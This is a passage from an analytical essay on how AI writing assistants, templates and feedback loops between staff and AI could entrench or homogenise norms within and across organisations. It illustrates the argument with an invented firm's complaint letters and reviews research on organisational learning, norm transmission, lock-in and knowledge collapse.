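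Unlike a mediator, a drafting assistant produces a letter without information about what the 200 employees think about candour. The views in a mediator's statement come from the group, and members can object to it. If they approve it openly, each member also learns what the others accept, and a norm depends partly on that knowledge. A firm could use an assistant as a mediator by asking staff how complaints should be answered and having it draft a policy for them to criticise. Its summaries would still emphasise some views over others, so a consistent slant could influence the result.

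Agreement has a cost, however, if it comes before a group has learned enough. A classic model of organisations shows why.

### March's model of organisational learning

James March's *Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning* (1991) is about the balance between searching for new knowledge (exploration) and refining what an organisation already knows (exploitation). In his simulation, the outside world has 30 features, each set at random to +1 or −1. Each of the organisation's 50 members has a belief of +1, −1 or 0 (no opinion) about every feature. The organisation also has a code, its official view of each feature, which March compares to procedures and rules. The code starts at 0 for every feature.

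Members and the code then learn from each other in every period:

- Where the code has an opinion, each member who disagrees adopts it with probability p₁. This is the rate of socialisation.
- The code moves towards the majority opinion among members whose beliefs are more accurate overall than its own. A second rate, p₂, determines how readily it does so.

Learning stops once the members' beliefs fully match the organisation's code, even if those beliefs are wrong. March found that the organisation ends up with the most knowledge when the code changes quickly to reflect what members know and the members learn slowly from the code. Members who conform quickly give up their correct but unusual beliefs before those beliefs can enter the code.

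Suppose the code is wrong about one feature and 12 of the 50 members are right. If p₁ is 0.9, each of the 12 has a 1 in 1,000 chance of still holding the correct belief after three periods, so the belief has almost certainly disappeared. If p₁ is 0.1, about nine of them will still hold it, and the code can still learn it from them. In *Balancing Exploration and Exploitation in Bottom-Up Organizational Learning Contexts*, Walker (2018) draws the general lesson that organisations need some variety of belief to learn over the long term.

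An assistant could greatly increase the rate at which employees learn the firm's norms. An employee might once have absorbed the firm's approach to complaints over a year, with mistakes and exceptions, whereas the assistant gives her a version of it for every letter from the first day. If nobody revises the assistant's instructions when experienced staff find something better, the rate at which the firm learns from its employees stays low. This combination is harmful in March's model, though nobody has measured either rate in an office.

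The model also supports shared codes more than this lesson suggests. *Exploration and Exploitation Revisited*, which builds on March's original program, stresses his finding that a well-organised group can learn things its members could not learn alone. In the model, however, the code has the large advantage of being able to identify the better-informed members. A firm may not know which of its employees are right about candour, and some of their disagreement is about values, which facts about the outside world would not settle.

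### Adding AI to the model

*Coordinating Human and Machine Learning for Effective Organizational Learning* (Sturm, Gerlach and colleagues, 2021) simulates organisations in which machine-learning systems contribute knowledge alongside people. In the simulations, these systems could reduce an organisation's need for people to search for new ideas. People's adjustments to the systems mostly helped, but could become harmful under certain conditions. Relying on the systems' knowledge could also help when the environment changed quickly, provided that the organisation invested heavily in setting up the systems and coordinated them well with staff.

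These results weaken the case against fast socialisation, since a machine that finds new ideas could replace some of the variety lost when employees conform. But the simulations are less reassuring about the invented firm, because its assistant repeats the same style of letter, whereas the simulated machine-learning system learns from results.

In *Exploring Human and Artificial Intelligence Collaboration and Its Impact on Organizational Performance*, Sturm (2023) studied traders on a working trading desk who chose a computer program to execute each order. Their firm also had a machine-learning system that made the same kind of choice. For the first 56 working days, the traders did not see the system's advice, and their choices matched what it would have advised in 5.3% of trades. Over the next 40 days, the firm showed them the advice, and their choices matched it in 34.0% of trades.

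The combined performance of the traders and the system also improved, and traders tended to do better when they followed the advice, although the system alone was no better than they were. Sturm suggests that the advice gave traders a relatively safe way to try strategies that had worked for others, since the system had learned partly from human trades. Traders followed the advice less in difficult markets, where they used it mainly to reflect on what the firm had learned. The study compared one desk before and after the change, without a control group, so market conditions may explain part of the improvement.

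The advice could broaden each trader's range of strategies by suggesting unfamiliar ones. But it may have reduced variety across the desk, because everyone received advice from the same system. The reported figures don't show whether it did, because they compare the traders with the system, not with each other. The traders also had an advantage that customer-service staff often lack, because each trade had a measurable outcome and a bad habit would eventually show up in their results.

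Newer papers on generative AI disagree about its likely effect, though their arguments are so far mostly theoretical. *Dynamic Capabilities for AI-Enabled Exploration* (2026) argues that it encourages exploration because firms can test many ideas digitally. *Knowledge Activation* (2026) discusses collections of written instructions that tell AI agents how a firm develops software. It warns that a firm with instructions for nearly everything could fall into what March called a competency trap, becoming more efficient at a practice that is not the best one. Where no instruction exists, the agent has to work out its own approach, which leaves some room for new practices. Both arguments could be right about the same firm if its AI assistant suggested dozens of new services in planning meetings but answered every complaint in the same way.

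## How documents, routines and the training of newcomers preserve a shift

If 30% of the invented firm's staff leave every year, only about 69 of the original 200 will still work there after three years. By then the vendor will probably have replaced the AI model too. If staff still promise to look into every complaint, many of them will have learned the practice without seeing the drafts that started it.

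### Experiments with a light that seems to move

A stationary point of light in a dark room appears to move, and people disagree about how far. In *An Experimental Approach to the Study of Attitudes*, the psychologist Muzafer Sherif describes how people who estimate the distance alone each settle on their own typical figure, while people who estimate it together settle on a shared one. Since the light never moves, a group cannot learn from anything in the room that its norm is wrong.

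Jacobs and Campbell (1961), in *The Perpetuation of an Arbitrary Tradition Through Several Generations of a Laboratory Microculture*, used this illusion to test how long a norm outlasts the people who introduced it. They placed one to three confederates in groups of two to four people. The confederates claimed that the light moved 15 or 16 inches, whereas people judging without confederates said about 4. After each set of judgements, or "generation", one member left and a new participant arrived. The confederates left first, followed by the participants who had heard them.

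Estimates fell sharply towards the natural level in every version of the experiment, though some exaggeration lasted for several generations after the last confederate had gone. Jacobs and Campbell had expected the norm in their strongest version to last without visible decline. They thought the norm decayed because each newcomer gave slightly lower estimates than the people they learned from, and then served as a model for the next newcomer.

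MacNeil and Sherif (1976), in *Norm change over subject generations as a function of arbitrariness of prescribed norms*, thought this norm had collapsed because it was implausible. It was far from what people would naturally say, and it allowed only an inch of variation, when natural estimates spread over about 7 inches. In their own experiment, confederates gave estimates spread over 7 inches and centred on either 12 or 18. Each group had four members, all male high-school students or confederates, who each called out 30 estimates per generation. Confederates were present for the first three generations, and eight more generations followed without them.

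| Generation after the last confederate left | 12-inch norm: median | 12-inch norm: estimates in the original range | 18-inch norm: median | 18-inch norm: estimates in the original range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 11.2 inches | 91% | 16.5 inches | 63% |
| Fourth | 9.5 inches | 72% | 7.7 inches | 5% |
| Eighth | 7.5 inches | 27% | 6.0 inches | 2% |

By the fourth of these generations, no group member had ever heard a confederate. Most estimates in the 12-inch groups still fell within the range the confederates had set, but the 18-inch norm had almost disappeared. Groups that never had confederates ended with a median of 4.5 inches. Each time a member changed, the gap between a group's estimates and that median shrank by an average of about 11% in the 12-inch groups and about 23% in the 18-inch groups. By the eighth generation, the differences in medians were no longer statistically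 significant, but with only two groups in each condition, a lasting difference would have been hard to detect.

If the same pattern holds in offices, a mild slant should last longer than an extreme one. A newcomer who finds the firm's letters absurd will probably write her own. She has little reason to change a letter with an apology for the inconvenience and a promise to look into it, because it sounds like what many firms send.

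Convenience also seems to preserve a practice. MacNeil and Sherif describe a 1971 experiment by Weick and Gilfillan in which teams of three had to choose numbers that added up to a target without communicating, a task that at least 25 procedures could solve. The researchers taught each team either an easy procedure or a difficult one, then replaced members one at a time for 11 generations. By the fourth generation, teams taught a difficult procedure had changed to an easier one. Teams taught an easy procedure kept it to the end, although others would have been just as easy. A ready-made reply to a complaint takes very little effort to use, and staff may keep it simply because they have no reason to look for another.

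Lynne Zucker (1977) used the same illusion, but varied whether participants learned from someone they took to be another participant, a fellow member of an organisation, or the holder of a position in it. Tolbert and Zucker (1994), in *Institutional Analyses of Organizations*, report that judgements lasted longer when participants saw them as belonging to a role rather than an individual, and as facts that existed independently of anyone present. Participants also passed such judgements on more reliably and resisted changing them. An organisational title carried no information about the light, so the added persistence came from how participants regarded the source.

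A template in a firm's shared folder is much like a judgement from an office-holder, because it carries the firm's name and a new employee probably doesn't know who wrote it. People in the study by Chen and colleagues were less willing to adopt a description they thought an AI had written, but employees can't react that way to a file that doesn't show where its wording came from.

### What writing adds

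Participants in the light experiments passed the norm on aloud, so each newcomer learned a version that had already drifted. A document prevents this drift because the tenth newcomer reads the same text as the first.

Suppose that newcomers to the invented firm arrive with a score of 80 for admitting faults at once, that the template implies a score of 50, and that each newcomer moves 90% of the way from her original score to that of whatever she learns from. The first newcomer reads the template and ends at 53. If she trains the second, who trains the third, and so on, the tenth ends at about 69.5. If all ten read the template instead, the tenth also ends at 53. The 90% is invented, and real newcomers learn from both people and files. The calculation shows only that a norm can fade when people pass it on in conversation but persist when they learn it from a document, even if each person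 resists it equally in both cases.

English spelling is a written norm that has outlived its origins. MacNeil and Sherif trace many of its awkward rules to Norman-French scribes who wrote English words by French conventions, and people still consult dictionaries to follow those rules. MacNeil and Sherif also describe a spoken norm that disappeared. Before the Second World War, enlisted men in the United States Army addressed officers in the third person ("Does the lieutenant want his coffee now?"). Within about a year of the war starting, only a few old soldiers still did. MacNeil and Sherif attribute the loss to the influx of civilian recruits and other changed conditions, not to the lack of a written rule, so the two examples only suggest that writing helps preserve norms.

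Documents can also have no effect. Tolbert and Zucker discuss an influential argument by John Meyer and Brian Rowan (1977) that organisations often adopt formal structures to look legitimate, while daily work goes on much as before. A firm could have a policy on candour that nobody has opened since a manager approved it. Tolbert and Zucker, like Herrmann, think a rule counts only if people act on it, so the documents that matter most are those staff use in their work, such as templates, rather than those that describe the firm's values.

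### One template in the invented firm

Suppose six team leaders meet to discuss late deliveries. Most want to admit the firm's fault at once. One points out that the courier's tracking data have been wrong for a fortnight, and they agree to check each case until the courier fixes the problem. The AI's summary reads, "The team agreed to investigate before accepting responsibility." This is accurate enough that nobody corrects it, but it omits the reason and the time limit.

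A manager asks the assistant to turn the summary into a standard reply. He checks the draft for mistakes, finds none and approves it. It goes into the document store as "Late delivery: standard reply", with a date but no author.

The courier repairs its tracking system a week later, which removes the reason for the template's caution, but nobody connects the repair with the template. A new employee searches for guidance on late deliveries, finds the template and sends it. Another asks the assistant for a reply about damaged goods. The software retrieves the late-delivery template as the closest example, and the model drafts a reply in the same style. In the autumn the vendor replaces the model that first wrote the cautious wording. The new model might admit faults readily if it had nothing to copy, but it receives the same template and produces the same kind of letter.

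Finally, the assistant helps managers draft annual reviews. It compares employees' letters with the standard replies. It praises one employee for consistency and advises another, who admits faults when she is sure of them, to follow the approved wording. Before the reviews, staff could have seen the template as a convenience. The reviews give them evidence that the firm expects them to use it, which brings the practice much closer to a norm in Bicchieri's sense.

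No published study appears to have followed an AI-written document through a sequence like this. Each step is ordinary, but the whole sequence happens only if several people in a row leave the text unchanged, and one manager who remembered the tracking problem could have stopped it.

### How repeated work changes a routine

Research on organisational routines suggests that a practice is not the same as its template. In *Towards a theory of micro-institutional processes*, Zucker and Oliver Schilke discuss routines, along with legitimacy, trust and social influence, as mechanisms through which practices become institutions. But routines can also lead to change, as Martha Feldman and Brian Pentland argued in *Reconceptualizing Organizational Routines as a Source of Flexibility and Change* (2003).

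Feldman and Pentland distinguish people's general idea of a routine (its ostensive aspect) from the particular occasions on which they carry it out (its performative aspect). People use the general idea to guide what they do and explain it to others, and each performance can in turn change the idea. A written procedure is an artefact that may influence both aspects, but it isn't the routine itself.

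At the invented firm, the general idea might be "we look into late deliveries and then reply". One employee starts adding a sentence to replies that admits fault whenever the tracking record clearly shows the firm caused the delay. Colleagues notice that customers respond more politely, and they start adding the sentence too. After a few months, staff include the admission when they explain the routine to newcomers, so small changes in practice have changed the general idea even though nobody has edited the template.

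An assistant could make this kind of change rarer. Employees who all start from the same draft will produce fewer small variations, and so fewer accidental improvements, than employees who write from memory. Correcting one letter also leaves the template unchanged, so the next person has to make the same correction again. The firm then learns slowly from its staff, as in the harmful case in March's model.

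AI could also make documents easier to change. Tolbert and Zucker assume that creating a new structure takes more resources than maintaining an old one, and see the resources needed to assess alternatives as one reason organisations are slow to change. An assistant that can revise forty templates in an afternoon considerably reduces the work of rewriting. It helps less with finding out that a template is wrong, because that depends on somebody remembering why it exists or noticing how customers react. Easier revision probably helps firms that already review their documents and makes little difference to those that don't.

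### Asking the AI before asking a colleague

Colleagues can supply what the template leaves out if newcomers ask them, but some employees now ask an AI first. For *How AI is transforming work at Anthropic*, Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its own engineers and researchers in August 2025 and interviewed 53 of them. Claude had become the first place employees took questions they used to ask colleagues, and some interviewees reported fewer opportunities for mentoring and collaboration. One regretted that "More junior people don't come to me with questions as often." In the survey, 42% used Claude every day to understand existing code, which a new engineer would once have asked a colleague to explain.

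Anthropic's staff are far from typical. They build the product, had early access to it and reported using it in 59% of their work. The company recruited respondents through internal channels and direct outreach, which may have favoured enthusiasts. The finding about colleagues comes from interviews, so it doesn't show what share of questions moved away from colleagues.

A broader survey suggests that asking AI first is still a minority habit. ELMO Software, which sells human resources software, surveyed 1,068 Australian employees between January and June 2026. Dobson (2026), in *Why ask a colleague when you can ask Claude?*, reports that one in seven turned to AI for work advice before a manager or colleague, while 42% went to a person first and 44% said it depended on the task. At the same rate, about 29 of the invented firm's 200 employees would ask the AI first. ELMO has a commercial interest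 in how workplaces use technology, and the survey relies on employees' own accounts of what they do.

The most common reasons for choosing AI were speed (57%), convenience (44%) and better answers (44%), but 28% said they didn't want to bother a colleague. Newcomers have the most reason to feel that way. A new employee who can ask the assistant the same basic question three times without embarrassment may learn the firm's procedures faster than one who waits until her team leader looks free. Using the assistant may also give a newcomer more consistent answers and help her avoid bad shortcuts that a colleague would have taught her.

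A newcomer who learns a rule from an AI assistant may not learn the reason for it or when people ignore it. An experienced colleague who was asked about late deliveries might say, "We only started checking first because the tracking was broken. If you can see it's our fault, just say so." The assistant can't pass this on unless somebody wrote it down. It may even make up a plausible reason, such as protecting the firm from legal claims, and the newcomer couldn't easily tell that it was wrong. Tolbert and Zucker note that new members, who don't know how a practice began, tend to treat it as a "social given". An assistant that explains only the rule would strengthen that tendency.

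Several of Anthropic's interviewees described knowledge of this kind. One said the biggest obstacle to using Claude was that, by default, it lacked much of what the interviewee knew about the team's code. Others made design decisions themselves when these required knowledge of the organisation. A security engineer recalled that Claude once proposed a clever but dangerous solution, and that it took experience to see the danger. These employees already had the knowledge they used to check the AI, but someone who joins now may have fewer chances to acquire it.

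Established staff also lose something when newcomers stop bringing them questions. If three newcomers in a month ask a team leader why the firm never admits a late delivery, she may realise that the rule no longer serves a purpose. If they ask the AI assistant instead, she may never know that anyone was puzzled. Dobson raises a similar concern that human resources staff would not know what career advice the AI had given.

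None of this is inevitable when an organisation uses AI. If the meeting summary had recorded the tracking problem and the date for reviewing the decision, every newcomer could have learned about both from the assistant, even after all six team leaders had left. People often forget such reasons too. The surveys don't show whether newcomers who ask an AI understand their firm's norms better or worse than those who ask colleagues, and nobody seems to have tested this.

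### Does AI-polished dissent carry less weight?

A firm can also discover that a template is wrong when people openly disagree with it. Tolbert and Zucker describe how people harmed by a practice can stop it from becoming established if they organise against it. An assistant might help such people put their case, but it might also blunt what they say. Suppose an employee writes, "This template makes us look as if we're hiding something," and asks the assistant to make it more professional. If the result is "I'd welcome a conversation about how we could further strengthen transparency," her manager may not realise that she is objecting.

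The News International's *Study reveals AI can silence employees, not just help them* (2026) claims that polishing a difficult message with a chatbot doesn't remove the risk of speaking up, and may undermine the message. Although the headline suggests a single study, the article draws on six. As the article describes them, none tested dissent that people had polished with AI.

| Research cited | What it found | What it leaves open |
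|---|---|---|
| Noy and Zhang | ChatGPT cut the time for writing tasks by 40% and raised quality by 18% | Whether people use the help to disagree |
| He and colleagues, 203 service employees | Greater awareness of AI went with fewer suggestions and safety warnings | Whether writing with AI has this effect |
| Lin and He, 319 hotel employees in China | Awareness of AI encouraged speaking up among those who had managers' support and were eager to learn | The same question |
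| Wang and colleagues (2026) | People were more willing to raise analytical concerns, but not emotional ones, with an algorithmic manager than a human one | How human managers receive AI-assisted objections |
| Cardon and Coman, 1,100 participants | Readers doubted a writer's sincerity when AI had given medium or high assistance | Whether they also discount the writer's objections |
| Dong and colleagues, 500 US workers | Employees spoke up more when their organisation listened, not when its AI improved | Whether AI changes how well organisations listen |

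The two surveys of service and hotel employees have conflicting results, and both concern people's awareness of AI rather than their use of it to write. Cardon and Coman's result is the most relevant. A reasonable extension of it is that a manager who doubts that an employee means what she has written may take her objection less seriously. But readers might judge a complaint about policy differently from other messages, particularly if it contains facts they can check.

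AI could also increase the number of objections, because people who struggle with formal writing would find it easier to send one. If, to use invented figures, managers received 50% more objections but each was 30% less likely to lead to action, the number that led to action would still rise by 5%. Evidence that people doubt the sincerity of AI-assisted objections therefore can't settle whether dissent becomes weaker overall. A proper test would have employees raise the same concerns with and without an assistant, and record how many objections they sent and what managers then did.

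When a document preserves a norm, editing the document matters more than how managers respond to an employee who speaks frankly about the norm. A manager may thank her warmly, but unless somebody edits the template, the next newcomer will find the same reply in the folder.

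## Feedback between staff and AI, and convergence across organisations

An AI assistant that searches a firm's documents takes in employees' views and also gives employees text to read. In the invented firm, six team leaders made a temporary decision that became a template, and the assistant later presented it to the whole staff as the standard reply. If staff come to agree with it and write training notes that say the same, the assistant will find those notes too. A new employee who asks about late deliveries will then get an answer that seems to rest on several documents, although all of them go back to one meeting.

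A feedback loop forms when an AI learns from people whose views it has already influenced. In the averaging models with an AI that never updates, opinion drifts towards a fixed point, but in a feedback loop the AI's position moves too. People may also become more confident without learning anything new, because they mistake their own view, repeated by the AI, for someone else's.

Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno distinguish this from model collapse, in which models lose information about the real world because developers train them on text that other models wrote. Developers can limit model collapse by keeping older data and filtering out machine-written text. But filtering doesn't break a feedback loop that includes people, because an employee who learned a view from the assistant may write it down in her own words, and her note will count as human text.

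### A model of lock-in

*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) presents a mathematical model of how such a loop could produce lock-in, a state in which one belief dominates a group and contrary evidence no longer dislodges it. In the model, members of a group try to estimate a quantity, such as the percentage of late deliveries that are the firm's own fault. In each round, every member gets new private evidence that is noisy but right on average. A member who relied only on this evidence would get steadily closer to the true value.

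Members don't see each other's private evidence. Each reports an overall belief, which combines her private evidence with the beliefs that others have reported to her. A belief consists of an estimate and a level of confidence, and confidence changes as follows:

q(t + 1) = p(t + 1) + W q(t)

Here q(t) lists each member's overall confidence in round t, and p(t) lists the confidence that her private evidence alone would justify. The trust matrix W lists how much weight each member gives to each other member's reported belief. An entry of 0 means she ignores the report, 0.5 means she counts it at half its stated confidence, and 1 means she counts it in full. Unlike the weights in the DeGroot model, the entries in a row need not add up to 1, so a group's total confidence can grow.

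In the paper's main example, the group consists of one AI and N − 1 people who never talk to each other. The AI weights each person's belief by λ₁, and each person weights the AI's belief by λ₂.

Suppose an employee reports that the firm is at fault in 40% of cases. The AI includes her report in its summary of what staff think. She then reads the summary as independent evidence, so she counts her own evidence twice and reports her belief with more confidence. The AI treats this extra confidence as new information and passes it on to everyone. Each cycle from staff to AI and back multiplies the recycled confidence by (N − 1)λ₁λ₂.

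If that product is below 1, the echoes die away. If it is above 1, recycled confidence grows exponentially while confidence from private evidence grows only steadily, so new evidence soon has almost no effect. Qiu and colleagues prove that the group reaches the truth with probability 1 when the product is 1 or less, and 0 when it is more than 1. In all 15 of their simulations with a product of 1.1, the group settled on a false value.

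For the invented firm, N − 1 is 200.

| Weight the AI gives each employee (λ₁) | Weight each employee gives the AI (λ₂) | 200 × λ₁ × λ₂ | Outcome in the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.5 | Staff reach the truth |
| 0.05 | 0.2 | 2 | Staff lock in a false belief |
| 0.005 | 0.2 | 0.2 | Staff reach the truth |
| 0 | Any | 0 | No loop |

The last row describes a fixed model that has no access to staff views. It can still influence people, but it can't repeat their own opinions back to them. A feedback loop needs some route from staff to the AI, such as retraining on their conversations, a memory of earlier exchanges, or retrieval of documents they wrote. A loop can form without retraining. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) studied one among AI agents that ran only through accumulated recommendations, with the models unchanged. For a single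 firm, memory and retrieval probably matter more than retraining, because a vendor that retrains a model on millions of users' conversations gives any one firm's staff very little weight.

### How far the model applies to a workplace

The proof shows that the group's final belief will differ from the truth, but not by how much. In the second row of the table, evidence from the first six rounds has about 88% of the weight in the final belief, according to the model's equations. That is a lot of evidence, because 200 people contribute in each round. If one person's evidence in one round is typically wrong by 15 points, and the AI contributes none of its own, the locked-in belief would typically be wrong by only about half a point, though the staff would be far too confident in it.

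That reassurance depends on the model's assumptions that people's errors are independent and the truth stays the same. At the invented firm, the courier's tracking data were wrong for a fortnight, so everyone's evidence from those weeks would have been wrong in the same direction. This kind of loop is most dangerous when it starts during an unusual period, because staff who locked in a belief then would keep it after the courier repaired the system.

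Conversation between colleagues makes lock-in easier in the model. In the first row of the table, the product is 0.5, safely below the threshold. If each employee also gave a weight of 0.05 to the beliefs of ten colleagues, the firm would reach the threshold exactly. But people in the model share only their conclusions, whereas real employees can also say that a belief came from the assistant, and their colleagues can then discount it.

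Qiu and colleagues extended the model to trust that varies between people and changes slowly over time, and lock-in still follows if the loop stays strong enough. The extension doesn't cover a sudden loss of trust, which might happen if the assistant made an embarrassing mistake. Trust may also depend on the size of the group. Qiu and colleagues note that a poll of 5 million people may influence a reader less than a private discussion with five friends. This matters in the third row of the table, where the AI gives the staff's 200 reports together about as much weight as one person's, so the product cannot exceed 1 unless employees trust the AI's belief more than their own.

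In the model, no one checks the group's belief against the facts. Above the threshold, each employee's private evidence still favours the truth, but her overall belief doesn't move and she never notices the difference. A team leader who counted one month's late deliveries could notice it at once. Qiu and colleagues name fact-checking as a force against lock-in but leave open how strong it is. *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (2026) describes related work suggesting that it could matter a great deal. That work concerns Rogers' paradox, the finding that easy copying need not benefit a population in the long run, because people who copy stop discovering anything. The paradox disappears if people learn for themselves whenever copying the AI fails.

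Checking can't settle questions of value, such as how candid the firm should be. On those questions, a feedback loop between staff and AI could still make staff more confident in whichever view was common when the loop began.

### Simulated users and real conversations

Qiu and colleagues also simulated the loop with language models. They gave 100 AI agents opinions from a Reddit debating forum on four topics, including whether population decline is good for future generations. In each of 200 rounds, the agents consulted an "authority" and then updated their views. The authority was the same kind of model as the agents (GPT-4.1 Nano), and its beliefs came from theirs. On all four topics, opinions converged near one end of a 0-to-1 scale, at about 0.1 or 0.9.

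The agents' instructions probably explain some of this. They described the authority as having expertise, asked for a belief of fewer than ten words, and required an unambiguous stance. The agents also received no new evidence during the simulation. And language models may conform more than people do. *One Axis, No Brake* (2026) found that groups of AI agents that began mostly wrong settled confidently on the wrong answer, and that a correct minority lost to the majority in 71% to 100% of the relevant cases. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* cites story-revision experiments in which AI-only groups lost variety, while groups that included people kept a better balance between variety and creativity.

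Qiu and colleagues looked for evidence about people in WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with ChatGPT models through another website over about a year. They extracted the concepts that users mentioned and arranged them in a tree, with related concepts on neighbouring branches. Their main measure of variety is high when the concepts in a set of messages are far apart on the tree. They focused on concepts about morality, politics or religion, and tested whether the trend in variety changed direction when the site switched to a newer version of a model.

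| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 conversations over the whole period | Variety fell |
| GPT-3.5 conversations over the whole period | Variety rose |
| Trend after each of three version changes | Turned downward each time on the main measure |
| The last GPT-3.5 change, on six measures | Two clear downward turns, three unclear results, and one that leaned upward |
| The most active 1% of users, on six measures | All six pointed downward, two of them significantly |

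Qiu and colleagues suggest that variety may have risen in some cases because users found more things to do with the model. When the researchers counted all concepts, not only those about values, variety fell for both models.

Release dates are weak evidence of a feedback loop. A new version may differ from the old one in its abilities, its style and what it refuses to discuss, and any of these could change the subjects people raise. If variety starts to fall on the day of a switch, the switch may well have caused the fall, but not necessarily because the new version had learned from users' beliefs. Qiu and colleagues say they are not certain why the drops occurred. The subjects people raise with a chatbot are also a poor guide to their beliefs, since someone can stop asking about religion without changing her mind about it.

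### Slower updates and local systems

Later models suggest that how the loop is designed matters more than whether it exists. In *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues (2026) extended the DeGroot model with an AI that trains on a population's beliefs and feeds a summary back. If the AI updates slowly enough, a range of training weights reliably improves what people learn across different settings, but no such range exists if it updates too quickly. They also found that AI systems trained on local or topic-specific data improved learning in every setting they considered, and that replacing several of these with one global system worsened learning on at least one topic.

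This seems to conflict with March's model, where an organisation learns best if its code quickly takes up what members know. The difference is probably that March's code learns only from members who are better informed than it is. An AI that summarises everyone's beliefs doesn't select for better-informed members, and if it updates often, much of what it takes in repeats its last summary. The invented firm might therefore do better with separate assistants for deliveries and billing, each updated from checked results every few months, than with one assistant that remembers everything anyone tells it.

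*Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use* (2026) simulated 100 authors who wrote with AI help. Variety in their language fell, then levelled off. It fell faster, and to a lower level, when the shared model kept learning from the authors' text. Personalisation preserved some variety. In a version that mixed personal and shared feedback, the final variety was 0.171 when all feedback came from the author's own writing and 0.057 when it all came from the group's. But variety between people does not protect against error. Qiu and colleagues point out that personalising an AI replaces one large echo chamber with many small ones, and their theorem applies to a group of any size.

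### Why organisations come to resemble each other

Firms can also grow alike without any feedback loop, simply by using the same few models. Sociologists had studied similarity between organisations long before AI assistants existed. Endacott and Leonardi, in *Artificial Intelligence as an Endogenous Mechanism of Institutional Isomorphism*, start from the account that Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell gave in 1983, which has three routes:

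- **Coercive:** governments and public expectations press organisations to conform, for example by requiring a complaints procedure.
- **Mimetic:** organisations that are unsure what to do copy others.
- **Normative:** members of a profession carry the same standards into every firm that employs them.

All three can explain why a firm adopts AI. For example, a manager may buy an assistant because a competitor has one. Endacott and Leonardi argue that once a firm is using AI, the AI itself becomes another way for the firm to grow more like others. A vendor improves its product by learning from all of its customers, so the product tends to do what works best for the average customer. Each firm that uses it adopts some of that average practice, even if its managers know nothing about the other firms.

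Convergence through a shared AI assistant is less like coercion than like copying or professional training. It is partly like copying, except that nobody chooses whom to copy. It is also like professional training, since the same assistant teaches similar habits to employees of firms that have no contact with each other.

Endacott and Leonardi interviewed five developers at a company that sold an AI scheduling agent, along with fifteen of the agent's users. They spoke to thirteen of the users again six to nine months later. The agent had learned from all users' meetings, and a large share of those users were salespeople. Other users found their calendars filling up like a salesperson's. One, who managed partnerships for a government, said the agent had arranged meetings he would not have chosen. The study was small and had no comparison group. The agent also booked meetings by itself, whereas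 an employee can rewrite a draft written by AI. Endacott and Leonardi accept that they may have observed a practice spreading rather than a change in what organisations consider proper.

According to *The Instrumental Dissolution of Typing* (2026), DiMaggio and Powell's theory predicts that organisations will grow more alike in formal arrangements, such as policies and approval procedures, than in daily work. A shared assistant could have the opposite effect. Two firms might keep quite different policies on candour while their letters to customers became hard to tell apart.

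Companies are using AI in their writing. *More Than Human* examined companies' earnings calls from 2015 to 2024 and found that AI-generated language was widespread and increasing across industries. Esade's *When AI writes risk* describes a study of more than 5 million sentences from American companies' risk disclosures between 2019 and 2024. The study found that AI-generated writing rose 38% after ChatGPT launched. Neither result shows that companies now hold more similar views.

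### Experiments on variety

In experiments, AI usually improves each person's work but makes different people's work more alike. The review *Generative AI Use in Entrepreneurship* (2026) describes an experiment by Doshi and Hauser in which readers rated stories written with AI help as more creative than stories written without it, but the AI-assisted stories were more alike. It also describes an experiment in which people produced more ideas with AI than with a deck of creative prompts, but the ideas were more alike across users. Knowledge at Wharton's *Does AI Limit Our Creativity?* reports the same trade-off in research on brainstorming with ChatGPT.

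Convergence also appears outside writing, and with other kinds of AI. *AI and jobs* (2025) cites a study of 52,000 chess players who used AI to analyse their games. The feedback improved their play, but the players converged on similar openings, so the variety of strategies across the platform fell.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture* (2026) examined 61,565 programs submitted to 285 public competitions on the data-science site Kaggle between 2019 and mid-2026. After ChatGPT's release, many more programmers chose 42 for a setting whose value is arbitrary, and the syntax of their code became more alike. The variety of approaches to the problems did not shrink as much. If the same holds in offices, firms' letters could come to sound alike while the firms still differed from one another in how they treated customers.

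Kaggle may be a favourable case, though, because competitors get a score quickly and a leaderboard rewards anyone who finds a better approach than the rest. Customer-service teams usually have no quick score or leaderboard.

Almirall and Tucci (2026), in *Improving Today, Narrowing Tomorrow*, reach a similar view of shared practices from a model of firms searching for better ways to operate. Variety ran out quickly when firms copied whole designs from the leading firms, but lasted when they drew on a common stock of practices and judged for themselves which ones suited them. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno add measurable conditions, including how many companies supply the AI models, how similar the models' answers are, how differently people word their requests, and how often people act on the advice. They conclude that convergence is possible but not inevitable.

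### Knowledge collapse

Organisations could also lose knowledge if their members stop finding things out. Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026) model this possibility in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, a working paper that has not been peer reviewed. In their model, good decisions need general knowledge, which a community shares, and knowledge of the particular case, and effort produces both. For example, an employee who investigates a late delivery solves that customer's problem and also learns something about how the courier works that her colleagues can use later.

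If an AI gives an employee good advice about a case involving a courier, she has less reason to investigate. Her decision is no worse today, but the firm learns less about couriers. With less general knowledge, investigating also becomes less useful, so people do even less of it. When people's effort responds strongly enough to incentives and the AI's advice is accurate enough, general knowledge eventually falls to zero. More accurate advice can therefore leave people worse off in the long run, whereas better sharing of what people discover always helps. If AI can generate some useful data by itself, some general knowledge remains.

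The working paper cites falling activity on Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer each other's questions, and on parts of Wikipedia that ChatGPT can replace. *The tragedy of the cognitive commons* (2026), a critique, puts the decline in public knowledge sharing on Stack Overflow at 25%. This substantial loss of shared material doesn't show that programmers know less.

According to the same critique, the model assumes that AI cannot produce general knowledge, and nobody has measured how strongly people's effort responds to AI advice. The second point matters most, because collapse occurs in the model only if the response is strong. Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, objects that each generation in the model consists of identical people and disappears before the next arrives. Real communities include older members who pass on what they know, as an experienced team leader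 does. *Dynamics of Human-AI Collective Knowledge on the Web* (2026) models people's skill, the AI's skill and the archive of text they share, and finds several possible outcomes, including collapse, healthy growth, stagnation and recovery.

### The argument about culture as a whole

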